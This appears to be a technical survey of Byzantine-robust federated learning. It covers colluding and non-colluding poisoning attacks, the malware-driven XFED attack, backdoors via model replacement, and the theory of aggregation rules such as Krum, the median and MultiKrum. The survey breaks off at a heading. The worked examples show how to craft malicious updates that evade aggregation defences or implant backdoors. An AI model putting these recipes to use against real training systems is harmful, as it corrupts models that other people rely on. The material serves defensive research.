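Colluding attackers can break a rule that a single attacker can't. Suppose the server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is always the update closest to the average. Five honest clients return −4, −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −2. If a single attacker adds a distant value, the average moves only a sixth of the way toward it, so some honest value is always closer to the average than the attacker's.

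Two attackers can defeat this rule if one sends 75 and the other sends 10. The average of all seven values is then 10, so the server picks 10 and the model moves the wrong way. The server doesn't pick 75, but that value moves the average to the other attacker's value. Blanchard and colleagues describe this attack for vectors of any dimension and assume from then on that Byzantine clients cooperate.

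Mouri and colleagues doubt that large-scale cooperation among Byzantine clients is realistic. Earlier work usually assumes that the attacker controls about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million clients. To coordinate them, the attacker would need something like a botnet, with a command server that firewalls can detect and whose loss would end the attack. Phones also join and leave unpredictably, which makes coordination harder. When the clients are hospitals or companies, the attacker would instead have to break into several monitored networks.

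They therefore define a non-collusive attack, in which compromised clients share a goal but exchange no information while preparing their updates. Their scenario is malware that spreads through phones, detects when a phone takes part in federated training and alters the update before it leaves the device. Each copy has access only to its own phone's data and the sequence of models the server sends.

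XFED, their attack of this kind, computes the phone's honest update and shifts it in the opposite direction. The shift has to be large enough to do damage but small enough to pass for normal variation between clients. Since the attacker can't see the other updates, it estimates that variation from how far the shared model moves between rounds, assuming the two become similar as training settles.

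In tests of the XFED attack, 20% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, where the model was about 95% accurate without an attack, XFED reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points under both plain FedAvg and SignGuard, a defence that filters suspicious updates. The best colluding attack reduced accuracy under SignGuard by 25 points. Against a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter, XFED reduced accuracy by 12 points and the best colluding attack by 14. FLTrust, which compares updates with a gradient computed on a small trusted data set at the server, limited the drop in accuracy to about 7 points. Most of these experiments used IID data.

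The result supports the claim that attackers don't have to communicate during training, at least against some defences. But the definition excludes what each client knew beforehand, including the malware's code. All the infected phones apply the same rule to the same broadcast models, so the attacker has in effect coordinated them in advance. XFED still needs a fifth of the clients, and avoiding communication doesn't reduce the number of phones the malware has to infect.

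### One round or all of them

Blanchard and colleagues let the f Byzantine vectors occupy any positions in the list that the server receives. Their condition applies to each round separately, so the Byzantine clients can change from round to round, as long as no round has more than f.

If the identities were fixed, a server could keep records and exclude clients that repeatedly sent outliers. This works best when the same few machines report in every round. In one setting that Mouri and colleagues simulated, the server draws 500 of 50,000 clients per round, so each client reports about once in a hundred rounds and its record would build up slowly. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, the server cannot keep such records at all.

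How long an attacker has to stay active depends on its goal. In the one-parameter example, honest rounds pull w back towards 2.2 from wherever a single bad round leaves it, so an attacker who wants training to fail has to keep attacking. But a backdoor can outlast the round that introduced it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model has high backdoor accuracy for even one round, because even a temporary security hole is dangerous.

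### Training without a trusted server

All the threat models so far assume that the server is honest. A Byzantine server could ignore the clients' updates and send out any model it chose. One response is to remove the server and have each client send its gradient to all the others. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement.

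Every client now has to aggregate for itself, and a Byzantine client can interfere by sending its gradient to some clients but not others. Cambus and colleagues assume a broadcast protocol that prevents a client from sending different values to different recipients, which is what the treacherous commander does in the Byzantine generals problem. Honest clients may still collect different sets of gradients, compute different aggregates and end up with different models.

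Exact agreement would take f + 1 exchanges of messages in every round of training, which is slow. Cambus and colleagues require only that the honest clients' results lie within a small distance of each other. The clients exchange vectors, aggregate what they receive, and repeat this with the results a fixed number of times. The limit on the share of Byzantine clients falls from a half to about a third, as in the generals problem.

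The standard method for vectors gives a stronger guarantee that each honest client's result lies within the region spanned by the honest inputs. For K clients, f of them Byzantine, and a model with d parameters, it requires f < K/max(3, d + 1), so a million-parameter model would need over a million clients to tolerate one Byzantine client. Cambus and colleagues consider the method to be only of theoretical interest for machine learning. Their own algorithm has no such requirement, but its accuracy guarantee weakens in proportion to the square root of d. In their experiments with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, it reached over 78% accuracy in every setting.

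### Why theorists assume the worst

An omniscient, colluding attacker who can send any vector can also do everything a weaker attacker can. It can ignore what it knows, send what a faulty machine would send, or train honestly on false data. A guarantee against the strongest attacker therefore covers all the others, so an engineer doesn't have to guess which one to expect. The guarantee also holds if an attacker learns how the defence works. Bouhata and colleagues note that a temporary malfunction can change a machine's state and make it behave unpredictably, and it would be hard to give a realistic probability distribution for such behaviour.

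But guarding against the worst case means giving up some accuracy when the actual attack is mild or absent. Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They take the largest value of this ratio over all possible inputs and all possible identities of the honest clients. For every rule it is at least

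f/(m − 2f)

A small example shows where this comes from. Let m = 10 and f = 2, and suppose that eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two are Byzantine, the eight honest clients agree exactly, and a robust rule has to return 0. But the two may be honest clients with unusual data, while two of the eight are Byzantine. The honest average is then 0.25. The server can't distinguish these cases, so it has to return 0 in both. In the second case, the squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so the ratio is one-third, which matches the formula.

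With ten clients, the minimum ratio is 0.125 for f = 1, 0.75 for f = 3 and 2 for f = 4, so it rises steeply as f approaches half of m. Robust aggregation also harms honest minorities, because a rule that protects against two attackers must be able to ignore two honest clients. The error is small when honest updates are nearly identical, because their variance is small, but the same ratio can produce a large error on non-IID data.

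The worst-case assumption also applies only to the Byzantine clients. Honest clients are usually assumed to have IID data, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this is false for federated learning. They add that the guarantees concern convergence, and a model with a backdoor can still converge.

### A threat model for phones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues base their attacker on what malware on a phone could do. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients. It chooses their training data and training procedure, including the learning rate and number of epochs. It can also modify the trained model before submitting it and change its approach from round to round. It does not control the server's aggregation or the honest clients, which train correctly on their own data.

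Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model is in one respect as strong as Blanchard and colleagues', since a client that can change its parameters freely can send any vector. But it does not require the attacker to know the honest updates, and the attacker usually controls far fewer clients than in Blanchard and colleagues' model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues contrast their model with traditional data poisoning, where the attacker controls a significant part of the training data but not the training process.

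The table compares four of the threat models, all of which assume an honest server. In the last one, each malicious "client" can be as small as one example in a minibatch.

| | Blanchard and colleagues | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues (XFED) | Bouaziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | Any vector | Any model | An honest update, shifted | Images made to produce a chosen gradient |
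| How many | At most f of m | One or a few clients | 20% of clients in most tests | 1% to 48% of each batch |
| What it knows | The rule and all honest updates | Its own clients' data and the shared model | One device's data and the shared models | The rule, the parameters and similar data |
| Coordination | Full | One client, or several colluding | None during training | Full |
| When it acts | Every round | One round or several | Whenever the server draws its clients | Every step |
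| Honest data | IID | Non-IID | Mostly IID | IID |
| Goal | Prevent convergence | Backdoor | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy or slow training |

### Whether poisoned data can do the same

Many attackers can influence training only through the data. If someone types false text into an unmodified phone, the software still computes the gradient correctly, but from false examples. This is data poisoning, whereas an attacker who alters the update itself carries out model poisoning. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that data poisoning is trivially a case of model poisoning, since a client that controls its update can train on the poisoned data. It is much less obvious that data poisoning can reproduce any model poisoning attack. If it did, proofs about arbitrary updates would also apply to an attack that anyone with an account can carry out.

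The one-parameter model gives a case where it does hold. Suppose the client with examples A and B is honest and the attacker wants the model to settle at w = 0. The honest gradient at w = 0 is −6.5, so the attacker can hold the model there by sending +6.5 in every round. Training also settles at w = 0 if the attacker instead trains honestly on a single false example with x = 1 and y = −6.5, because the gradient of that example at w = 0 is +6.5.

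The honest values of y all lie between 1 and 5, so a label of −6.5 would look suspicious. If the server accepted only examples with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 5, poisoned data could push w no lower than 1, but this limit would not apply to a client that chooses the gradients it sends.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a general version of the equivalence. In their setting, each user has a personal model, and a penalty ties the personal models to a shared one. Ordinary federated learning is the limit in which the penalty becomes infinitely strong. They show that an attacker can steer the shared model to a given target with a convergent sequence of gradients if and only if a fixed data set can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

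The proof uses an intermediate attack, in which the attacker always reports the same false personal model. The attacker uses the limit of the gradient sequence to find a personal model that would produce nearly the same gradient. It then generates random inputs, labels them with that model, and supplies enough of them for honest training to recover that model.

The theorem requires that the losses be convex, that the learning rate be constant, and that a user who supplies enough consistent data end up with the personal model that the data describe. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this last property for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so the data do not determine a single set of parameters. For deep networks, the result therefore covers only the last layer,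 with the earlier layers fixed. It also applies only to attacks that converge, and it compares the final models rather than the steps of training.

For linear regression, a single false example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid such extreme inputs by supplying many examples instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

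Limits on robustness also apply to data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that no algorithm in their setting can guarantee a bounded error when half of the users poison their data. When f of the K users are poisoners and f is less than half of K, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than f/(K − f) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With 10 poisoners among 100 users, this factor is 1/9.

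Bouaziz and colleagues tested the question on neural networks. They took existing gradient attacks and searched for images whose gradients came as close as possible to the malicious ones. Each of their images consists of 3,072 numbers, while a network usually has far more parameters, so most gradients have no image that produces them.

The attack nevertheless worked in some settings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, three of four runs diverged when 1% of each batch was poisoned and the server used plain SGD with averaging. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the averaged gradient, the poisoned images only slowed training. At 20% poison, the network took 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best validation accuracy, which fell from 67.1% to 62.1%. When the attacker sent the malicious gradients directly instead of using poisoned images, 1% of the batch was enough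 to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with either optimiser. Poisoned images did less damage when they had to be closer to real photographs.

The attacker in these tests knows the current parameters and makes new images at every step. A federated client receives the parameters each round, but in FedAvg it then takes many local steps, and the same images would have to work for all of them. A person typing false text doesn't use the parameters or recompute the text at each step. Malware that can recompute its data every round can probably alter the update too, so its author would have little reason to poison the data, which is the weaker method.

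*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, for some data distributions, Byzantine updates can still increase generalisation error more than any data poisoning can. Generalisation error is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The two attacks differ in the rate at which this error shrinks, not just by a constant factor. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which covers the models an attacker can reach but not how well they generalise.

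In practice, an attacker may need far fewer clients if it can alter their updates directly instead of only poisoning their training data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 400 malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy through data poisoning. They needed only eight with model replacement, in which a client scales up its update so that it survives the averaging.

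## Why one client can control an average, and what robust rules guarantee

FedSGD and FedAvg both combine the clients' updates in a weighted average, which a single Byzantine client can set to any value. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for all linear rules, which multiply each update by a fixed non-zero weight and add the results. Robust rules are non-linear and limit how far f Byzantine clients can move the result, but the limit depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ.

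### One client against a linear rule

A linear rule has the form

F = λ_1·g_1 + λ_2·g_2 + … + λ_m·g_m

For the plain average, every λ_i is 1/m. Suppose that client m is Byzantine and wants the output to be some vector U. It sends

g_m = (U − λ_1·g_1 − … − λ_{m−1}·g_{m−1}) / λ_m

If Byzantine client m knows the honest updates u_i and the weights λ_i, it can make the weighted average equal any vector U by sending (U − Σ_{i≠m} λ_i u_i)/λ_m. When the server multiplies this by λ_m and adds the honest terms, those terms cancel and leave U. For example, if nine clients send 1 and the tenth wants the average to be −1, it sends −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. If it knows nothing about the honest updates and sends −1,000, the average is −99.1, which also ruins the round. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires identifying the Byzantine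 client.

In FedAvg, the updates are differences between models, Δ_k, and the weights are n_k/n_S. Once the clients have reported their n_k, this rule is linear too. An attacker a who wants the next model to be w′ sends

Δ_a = (n_S/n_a)·(w′ − w_t) − Σ_{k≠a} (n_k/n_a)·Δ_k

If all ten clients report 600 examples and the honest updates are 1, the attacker again needs an update of −19 to move the model by −1. If the attacker instead reports 60,000 examples, as in the earlier example of a false n_k, an update of −1.18 is enough. This is hardly longer than an honest update, so limiting update length would barely weaken the attack. Capping n_k limits the attacker's weight but leaves the rule linear.

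Even moderate errors from a few clients can noticeably reduce a model's accuracy. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a logistic regression on MNIST with 40 clients, two of which computed their gradients on false labels (9 − y instead of y). Under plain averaging, test accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

### Why half is the limit

If all honest clients send the same vector, a robust rule should return that vector. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) use this requirement as a sanity check in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. The requirement alone implies that no rule can work once half the updates are Byzantine.

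Suppose that half of the clients send a and the other half send b. As in the previous section's example with −3 and +3, the server can't tell which half is honest, yet it has to return a if the first half is honest and b if the second half is. Any value it returns is at least half the distance between a and b from one of them, and the attacker can make that distance as large as it likes. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the server would use the same probabilities in both cases. If the attacker controls more than half of the clients, the same argument applies when as many of them as there are honest clients send b and the rest send anything.

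The server can get past this limit only with information from outside the updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a server with some verified examples of its own can tolerate a Byzantine majority.

Noise can lower the limit further. In signSGD with majority vote, each client sends only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and the server moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the majority direction. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method converges if the Byzantine share is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest client gets a sign right. The tolerable share is one half if p = 1, about 44% if p = 0.9 and only 17% if p = 0.6. Near a minimum the gradient is small compared with the noise, so p approaches one half and the tolerable share approaches zero.

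### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions. Let g be the true gradient, F the rule's output when f of its m inputs are arbitrary, and α an angle of less than 90 degrees.

1. The inner product of the expected output with g is at least (1 − sin α)·‖g‖², which must be positive.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖^r is at most a linear combination of products of the honest estimate's moments, with orders that add up to r.

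Under the first condition, a small step against F lowers the loss on average. The average of −1 in the example above fails this condition because the honest gradient is 1, so the product of the two is negative. The second condition rules out outputs that point the right way on average but are occasionally so large that one step moves the model much too far.

Their own rule is Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following in each round.

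1. For each update, it finds the m − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. If several tie, it takes the one from the client with the lowest number.

In the earlier example of colluding attackers, five honest clients sent −4, −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −2, and the attackers sent 10 and 75. A rule that compared each update with all the others picked 10. With m = 7 and f = 2, Krum compares each update with only its three closest neighbours. The honest updates score 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, while 10 scores about 469 and 75 about 16,160. Krum picks −3.5, −3 or −2.5, which tie for the lowest score, depending on how the clients are numbered. The value 75 no longer helps the attacker who sent 10, because it is not among the three closest neighbours of any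 update, including 10.

Krum can still pick a Byzantine update. If both attackers send −2, the three copies of −2 have the lowest score. The proof must therefore show that any update Krum picks is close to honest ones. Of the m − 1 other clients, m − f − 2 are an honest client's neighbours and f + 1 are not. At most f of those f + 1 can be Byzantine, so at least one honest update is at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore limit an honest client's score, even if some of its neighbours are Byzantine. Krum picks a Byzantine update only if its score is at least as low as every honest client's, which keeps it close to its own honest neighbours. It has at least m − 2f − 2 of them, and the proof requires m > 2f + 2 so that this number is positive.

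Krum also needs less computation than searching every subset of m − f updates for the one with the smallest diameter. With 100 clients and ten attackers, that search covers about 17 trillion subsets, while Krum computes only 4,950 pairwise distances.

The proof also requires that noise be small compared with the gradient. If s is the standard deviation of an honest estimate (the square root of its expected squared distance from g), the condition is

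η(m, f)·s < ‖g‖

where η² = 2·(m − f + [f·(m − f − 2) + f²·(m − f − 1)]/(m − 2f − 2)). For m = 10 and f = 2, the bracket is 12 + 28 = 40. Dividing it by 4 gives 10, and η² = 2·(8 + 10) = 36, so η = 6. The gradient has to be more than six times as large as the noise.

In the one-parameter example from the first section, the gradient at w = 1 is −3 and the noise from a single example is about 2.24, so the condition fails even there. Larger minibatches reduce the noise. To meet the condition, each client needs more than 20 examples per minibatch at w = 1, more than 180 at w = 2, and about 650 at w = 2.1, close to the optimum of 2.2. At the optimum the gradient is zero, and no minibatch is large enough. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the model reaches a basin where the loss is almost flat. Inside that basin, Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

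With the same share of attackers, adding clients makes the condition harder to meet. For m = 100 and f = 20, η is about 36. The noise in an average, by contrast, falls as m grows. Krum lacks this benefit even when all clients are honest, because it uses one update and discards the others. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could reduce η.

### Median and trimmed mean

Other rules, such as the coordinate-wise median from the previous section, treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also does this, dropping a share β of the values at each end and averaging the rest. If nine clients send 1 and one sends −19, both rules return 1. On the seven values in the Krum example, the median is −2.5, and so is the mean after dropping two values at each end. The honest average is −3, so the attackers have shifted the result by 0.5, and sending 75 million instead of 75 would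 not shift it any further.

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate a model can be under such rules. They assume that each of m clients holds n_k examples from the same distribution and computes a gradient on all of them in every round. For strongly convex losses, they prove that the distance between the trained model and the best one is of the following order, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rule | Order of the error |
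|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | (f/m)/√n_k + 1/√(m·n_k) + 1/n_k |
| Trimmed mean | (f/m)/√n_k + 1/√(m·n_k) |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | (f/m)/√n_k + 1/√(m·n_k) |

The term 1/√(m·n_k) is the usual sampling error with m·n_k examples, and (f/m)/√n_k is the bias that the attackers can add. The two are equal when f = √m, so with 100 clients, ten attackers add about as much error as sampling does. Giving every client more data reduces both terms. The median's extra term, 1/n_k, comes from skewed gradients. With 100 clients and ten attackers, it is a tenth the size of either other term when each client has 10,000 examples, but twice the size when each has 25.

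The trimmed mean has a better rate than the median but needs stricter assumptions. The gradient distribution must have thin tails, whereas the median needs only bounded variance and skewness. The server must also set β at or above the true share of attackers, while the median requires no estimate of that share.

Neither theorem fits a large neural network well. The condition for the median holds only if there are several times as many clients as parameters, and the error bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues say their results' dependence on the number of parameters may not be the best possible. The experiment with false labels did not comfortably meet either requirement, but the median still restored accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

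### Measuring error by the spread of honest updates

(α, f)-resilience assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which makes it unsuitable for non-IID data. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a definition that makes no assumption about where the updates come from. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any m vectors x_i and any set S of m − f of them,

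‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(m − f)) · Σ_{i in S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average over S. In other words, κ is an upper limit on the ratio of squared error to honest variance from the previous section, so no rule can have κ below f/(m − 2f).

The table lists the values that Allouah and colleagues prove for four rules, omitting constant factors, along with the results for 100 clients. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

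| Rule | κ, up to a constant, with r = f/(m − 2f) | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | r·(1 + r) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.01 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

Small differences between rows aren't meaningful because the constants differ, but the difference in the f = 1 column is. As attackers become rarer, the trimmed mean approaches the honest average, while the other three rules can still miss it by about the typical distance between honest updates. Unlike the bounds of Yin and colleagues, these values don't depend on the number of parameters.

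A value of κ leads directly to a convergence guarantee. Suppose that clients send exact gradients, that the gradient of the honest clients' joint loss F_H changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the step size is 1/L. After T rounds, the server keeps the model from the round in which the aggregate was shortest. Allouah and colleagues show that the gradient at this model satisfies

‖∇F_H‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(F_H(w_0) − F_H*)/T

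where F_H* is the lowest value of F_H and G² is the limit on the spread of honest gradients introduced in the first section. The second term shrinks with more rounds and the first does not. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the model is near the best one.

### MultiKrum

Krum discards most of the updates it receives. MultiKrum averages the q updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that picks one update, removes it and recomputes all the scores before picking the next. Engineers usually prefer to compute the scores once, and Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof for that version in 2026. Their score uses m − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original score, and their proof requires only that f be less than half of m.

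They show that κ for MultiKrum is at most

((m − f)/(m − 2f)) · min{ (√2 + 1)², (√((m − 2f)/q) + √(2f/q) + f/q)² }

When attackers are rare, MultiKrum's bound equals Krum's until q reaches about 17% of m, and then it falls. For m = 100 and f = 10, the bound is 6.56 for Krum and 2.62 for MultiKrum with q = 90.

Bareilles and colleagues also prove that κ is at least 1.20 for Krum and at least 0.5 for MultiKrum in this case. Krum's lower bound of 1.20 is below MultiKrum's upper bound of 2.62, so the bounds don't show which rule is more robust, although experiments favour MultiKrum. The upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. If f = 0 and q = m, MultiKrum is the average and makes no error, but the formula gives 1.

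The example behind the lower bound shows how MultiKrum can fail. Let m = 10, f = 2 and q = 8. Two honest clients send −1, six send 0, and the two attackers send 0.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the group at 0 than the honest clients at −1 are, so MultiKrum keeps the attackers and drops those two honest clients. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is 1.33 times the honest variance, which is four times the lower bound for any rule.

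### The error that remains on non-IID data

A better proof could not entirely remove the term 4κG² from the convergence guarantee. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound of order (f/m)·G² on the squared gradient at the final model, and they state it for any learning algorithm.

The example behind the limit f/(m − 2f), in which eight clients send 0 and two send 1, extends to a whole training run. Suppose the eight report gradients of the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the two report gradients of ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The best model for the honest clients is w = 0 if the two are Byzantine, and w = 0.25 if they are honest and two of the eight are Byzantine. In both cases, the Byzantine clients behave like honest clients with different data in every round, so the server receives the same messages. It cannot tell the cases apart by training for longer, lowering the learning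 rate or keeping records of past rounds. Any model it chooses is therefore at least 0.125 away from the best model in one of the two cases.

More examples per client reduce this ambiguity only if the data are IID. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that good resilience on non-IID data requires some redundancy. If several honest clients hold similar unusual data, the server can ignore f clients without losing that kind of data altogether.

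Some rules lose more than the unavoidable amount. Suppose all three clients are honest and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average changes all three parameters, but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. This kind of loss, and the loss from sampling noise, can be reduced.

### Momentum removes the noise

Farhadkhani and colleagues deal with the noise by having each client send a running average of its gradients, called a momentum. Client k computes

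v_k ← β·v_k + (1 − β)·g_k

in each round and sends v_k instead of g_k, with β between 0 and 1. Random errors from different rounds partly cancel. If the model stood still, β = 0.9 would reduce the variance of each message to about a nineteenth, and β = 0.99 to about 1/200. On IID data, the honest messages therefore draw closer together, and a robust rule has to stay closer to their average.

But the model does move, so the running average contains gradients computed at older models. A larger β reduces the differences between clients but makes their average lag further behind the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance these effects with β = √(1 − 24ηL), where η is the learning rate. Longer runs use a smaller η and therefore a β closer to 1. They prove that, on IID data with f below half of m, the expected squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T and can become as small as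 desired. Krum with plain gradients had no such guarantee, because it stopped at the edge of the flat basin.

The experiments used MNIST with 15 clients and CIFAR-10 with 25, five of them Byzantine in each case. With momentum (β = 0.99), the robust rules reached about the same accuracy under four attacks as averaging did without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks stopped the same rules from learning properly. On CIFAR-10, a rule that failed the sanity check did equally badly with and without momentum, so momentum was not enough by itself.

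Momentum cannot remove the differences between clients' data, because they are the same in every round and so don't cancel. In Allouah and colleagues' non-IID analysis with momentum, the sampling noise fades as training continues, but a term of 36κG² remains.

### Mixing neighbouring updates

To reduce κ itself, Allouah and colleagues precede aggregation with a step they call nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the m − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule to these averages.

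For the seven values in the Krum example, the closest set of each honest update is the five honest updates, so all five become their average, −3. The attackers' 10 becomes −0.2, since its closest set contains four honest values, and their 75 becomes 15.5. The median of the mixed values is therefore −3, the same as the honest average, whereas the plain median was −2.5. If the attackers had sent values close to the honest ones, those values would have entered the averages and made the result less exact.

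If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes it to at most

κ′ = (8f/(m − f)) · (κ + 1)

This has the best possible order, f/m, but the factor of 8 matters in practice. With one attacker among 100 clients, mixing lowers the bound for Krum from 5.9 to about 0.56. With ten attackers, the bound rises from 6.56 to 6.72, so mixing does not improve the guarantee.

The gain was large in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and used momentum throughout. They divided the images very unevenly among the clients. The table gives each run's peak accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Bucketing is an older method that averages random groups of updates before aggregation.

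| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points. The results also show that κ is a poor guide to accuracy under particular attacks. The trimmed mean has the best κ of the four rules but, used alone, was much less accurate than the geometric median. Mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by more than 50 points, even though its κ in theory already has the optimal order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average cases instead of worst cases might explain this.

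### Learning the weights

Most robust rules give equal weight to all the updates they keep. On non-IID data, this can leave some kinds of example underrepresented once the server has dropped a few clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimises the weights along with the model. Its method, FedLAW, minimises Σ p_k·F_k(w) over the weights p_k and the model parameters w. The weights must add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and at most s of them may be above zero. With s = m − f and a cap of 1/(m − f), the server must choose m − f clients and weight them equally. A higher cap lets it favour some of them.

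Each training step takes two message exchanges. The server collects the gradients, takes a trial step with the old weights and sends out the trial model. The clients return their losses and gradients at that model. The server then raises the weights of clients whose original gradients agree with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers those of clients with high losses. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to meet the constraints and takes the real step. The linear-rule lemma doesn't apply, because the weights depend on what the clients send.

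A client can also lie about its loss, for example by reporting zero to gain weight. The resilience theorem of Parsa and colleagues allows any non-negative report, but it assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one. They propose enforcing this by norm clipping, which requires a bound close to the length of honest gradients. The theorem separates the error into parts due to differences in loss, differences in gradients, variation between clients and minibatch noise, and only the last disappears with larger batches. For a fixed share of attackers, the error bound grows with the number of clients, so it is weaker in this respect than a bound based on κ.

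In a test on MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious, the honest clients' weights soon stabilized while the attackers' weights stayed low. Parsa and colleagues designed the method for a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks, that take part in every round.

### Robust rules in FedAvg

The convergence theorems above assume that every client takes part and sends one gradient or momentum per training step. FedAvg meets neither condition. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness still applies to a single round because it covers any vectors, including the differences Δ_k. If the server replaces the average of the Δ_k with a robust rule, the squared error in that round is at most κ times the variance of the honest Δ_k. But sampling raises κ, and local steps change both the variance and the average that the rule estimates.

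With sampling, f has to cover the worst round rather than the typical one. In the previous section's example, 10% of the population was malicious and each round drew 100 clients, so f had to be about 25 instead of 10 to be safe over 1,000 rounds. That raises the lowest possible κ from 0.125 to 0.5. Drawing 1,000 clients per round requires an f of about 140 and lowers the minimum κ to about 0.2. With only ten clients per round, no f is safe, because there is about an 80% chance that attackers make up at least half of the clients in at least one of the 1,000 rounds.

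In the two-client example of client drift, taking more local steps leaves the model further from the optimum. Suppose that 90 honest clients are split equally between the example's two losses, so the best model is still at w = −0.5, and that ten Byzantine clients take part in every round. The server uses an ideal rule with κ = 0.125, and the attackers always cause the largest upward error it permits. The model settles 0.32 from the optimum with one local step of size 0.1 per round, and 0.52 away with five, because drift has moved the honest average and the honest updates differ more.

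A smaller learning rate removes most of the additional error. With five local steps of size 0.01, the model settles 0.34 from the optimum. Lowering the rate further can't bring that distance below 0.32, because the remaining error comes from the differences between the clients' data and how far κ allows attackers to shift the aggregate. As in ordinary FedAvg, a smaller rate also requires more rounds.

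Yin and colleagues analyze the extreme case in which each client trains to the minimum of its own loss and sends its model once. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of these models, and they prove that the error has the same order as for their median rule with many rounds. The proof requires quadratic losses and IID data. On non-IID data, the clients' own minima can lie far from the joint minimum, and their median may not be close to it even if all clients are honest.

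Momentum is also harder to use when the server samples clients. If each client reports about once in a hundred rounds, as in the earlier setting, a running average with β = 0.99 gives substantial weight to a client's last hundred or so gradients, which span about 10,000 rounds. The client computed most of them on models that the server replaced long ago, so the lag that Farhadkhani and colleagues had to balance against noise becomes much larger.

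## Attacks that aim to stop or spoil training

An untargeted attacker wants the final model to do badly on inputs in general. If w_T is the model after T rounds and F_H is the honest clients' joint loss, the attacker chooses its f vectors in each round to make F_H(w_T) as large as possible. To do this exactly, it would have to predict how honest clients respond in every later round, so most attacks pursue a simpler goal one round at a time. Let g be the gradient of F_H at the current model, and let a be the aggregate that the server computes from all the updates. For a small step size η,

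F_H(w − η·a) ≈ F_H(w) − η·⟨g, a⟩

where ⟨g, a⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). The step lowers the loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The attacker therefore tries to make the aggregate point away from the true gradient.

### Four ways for training to fail

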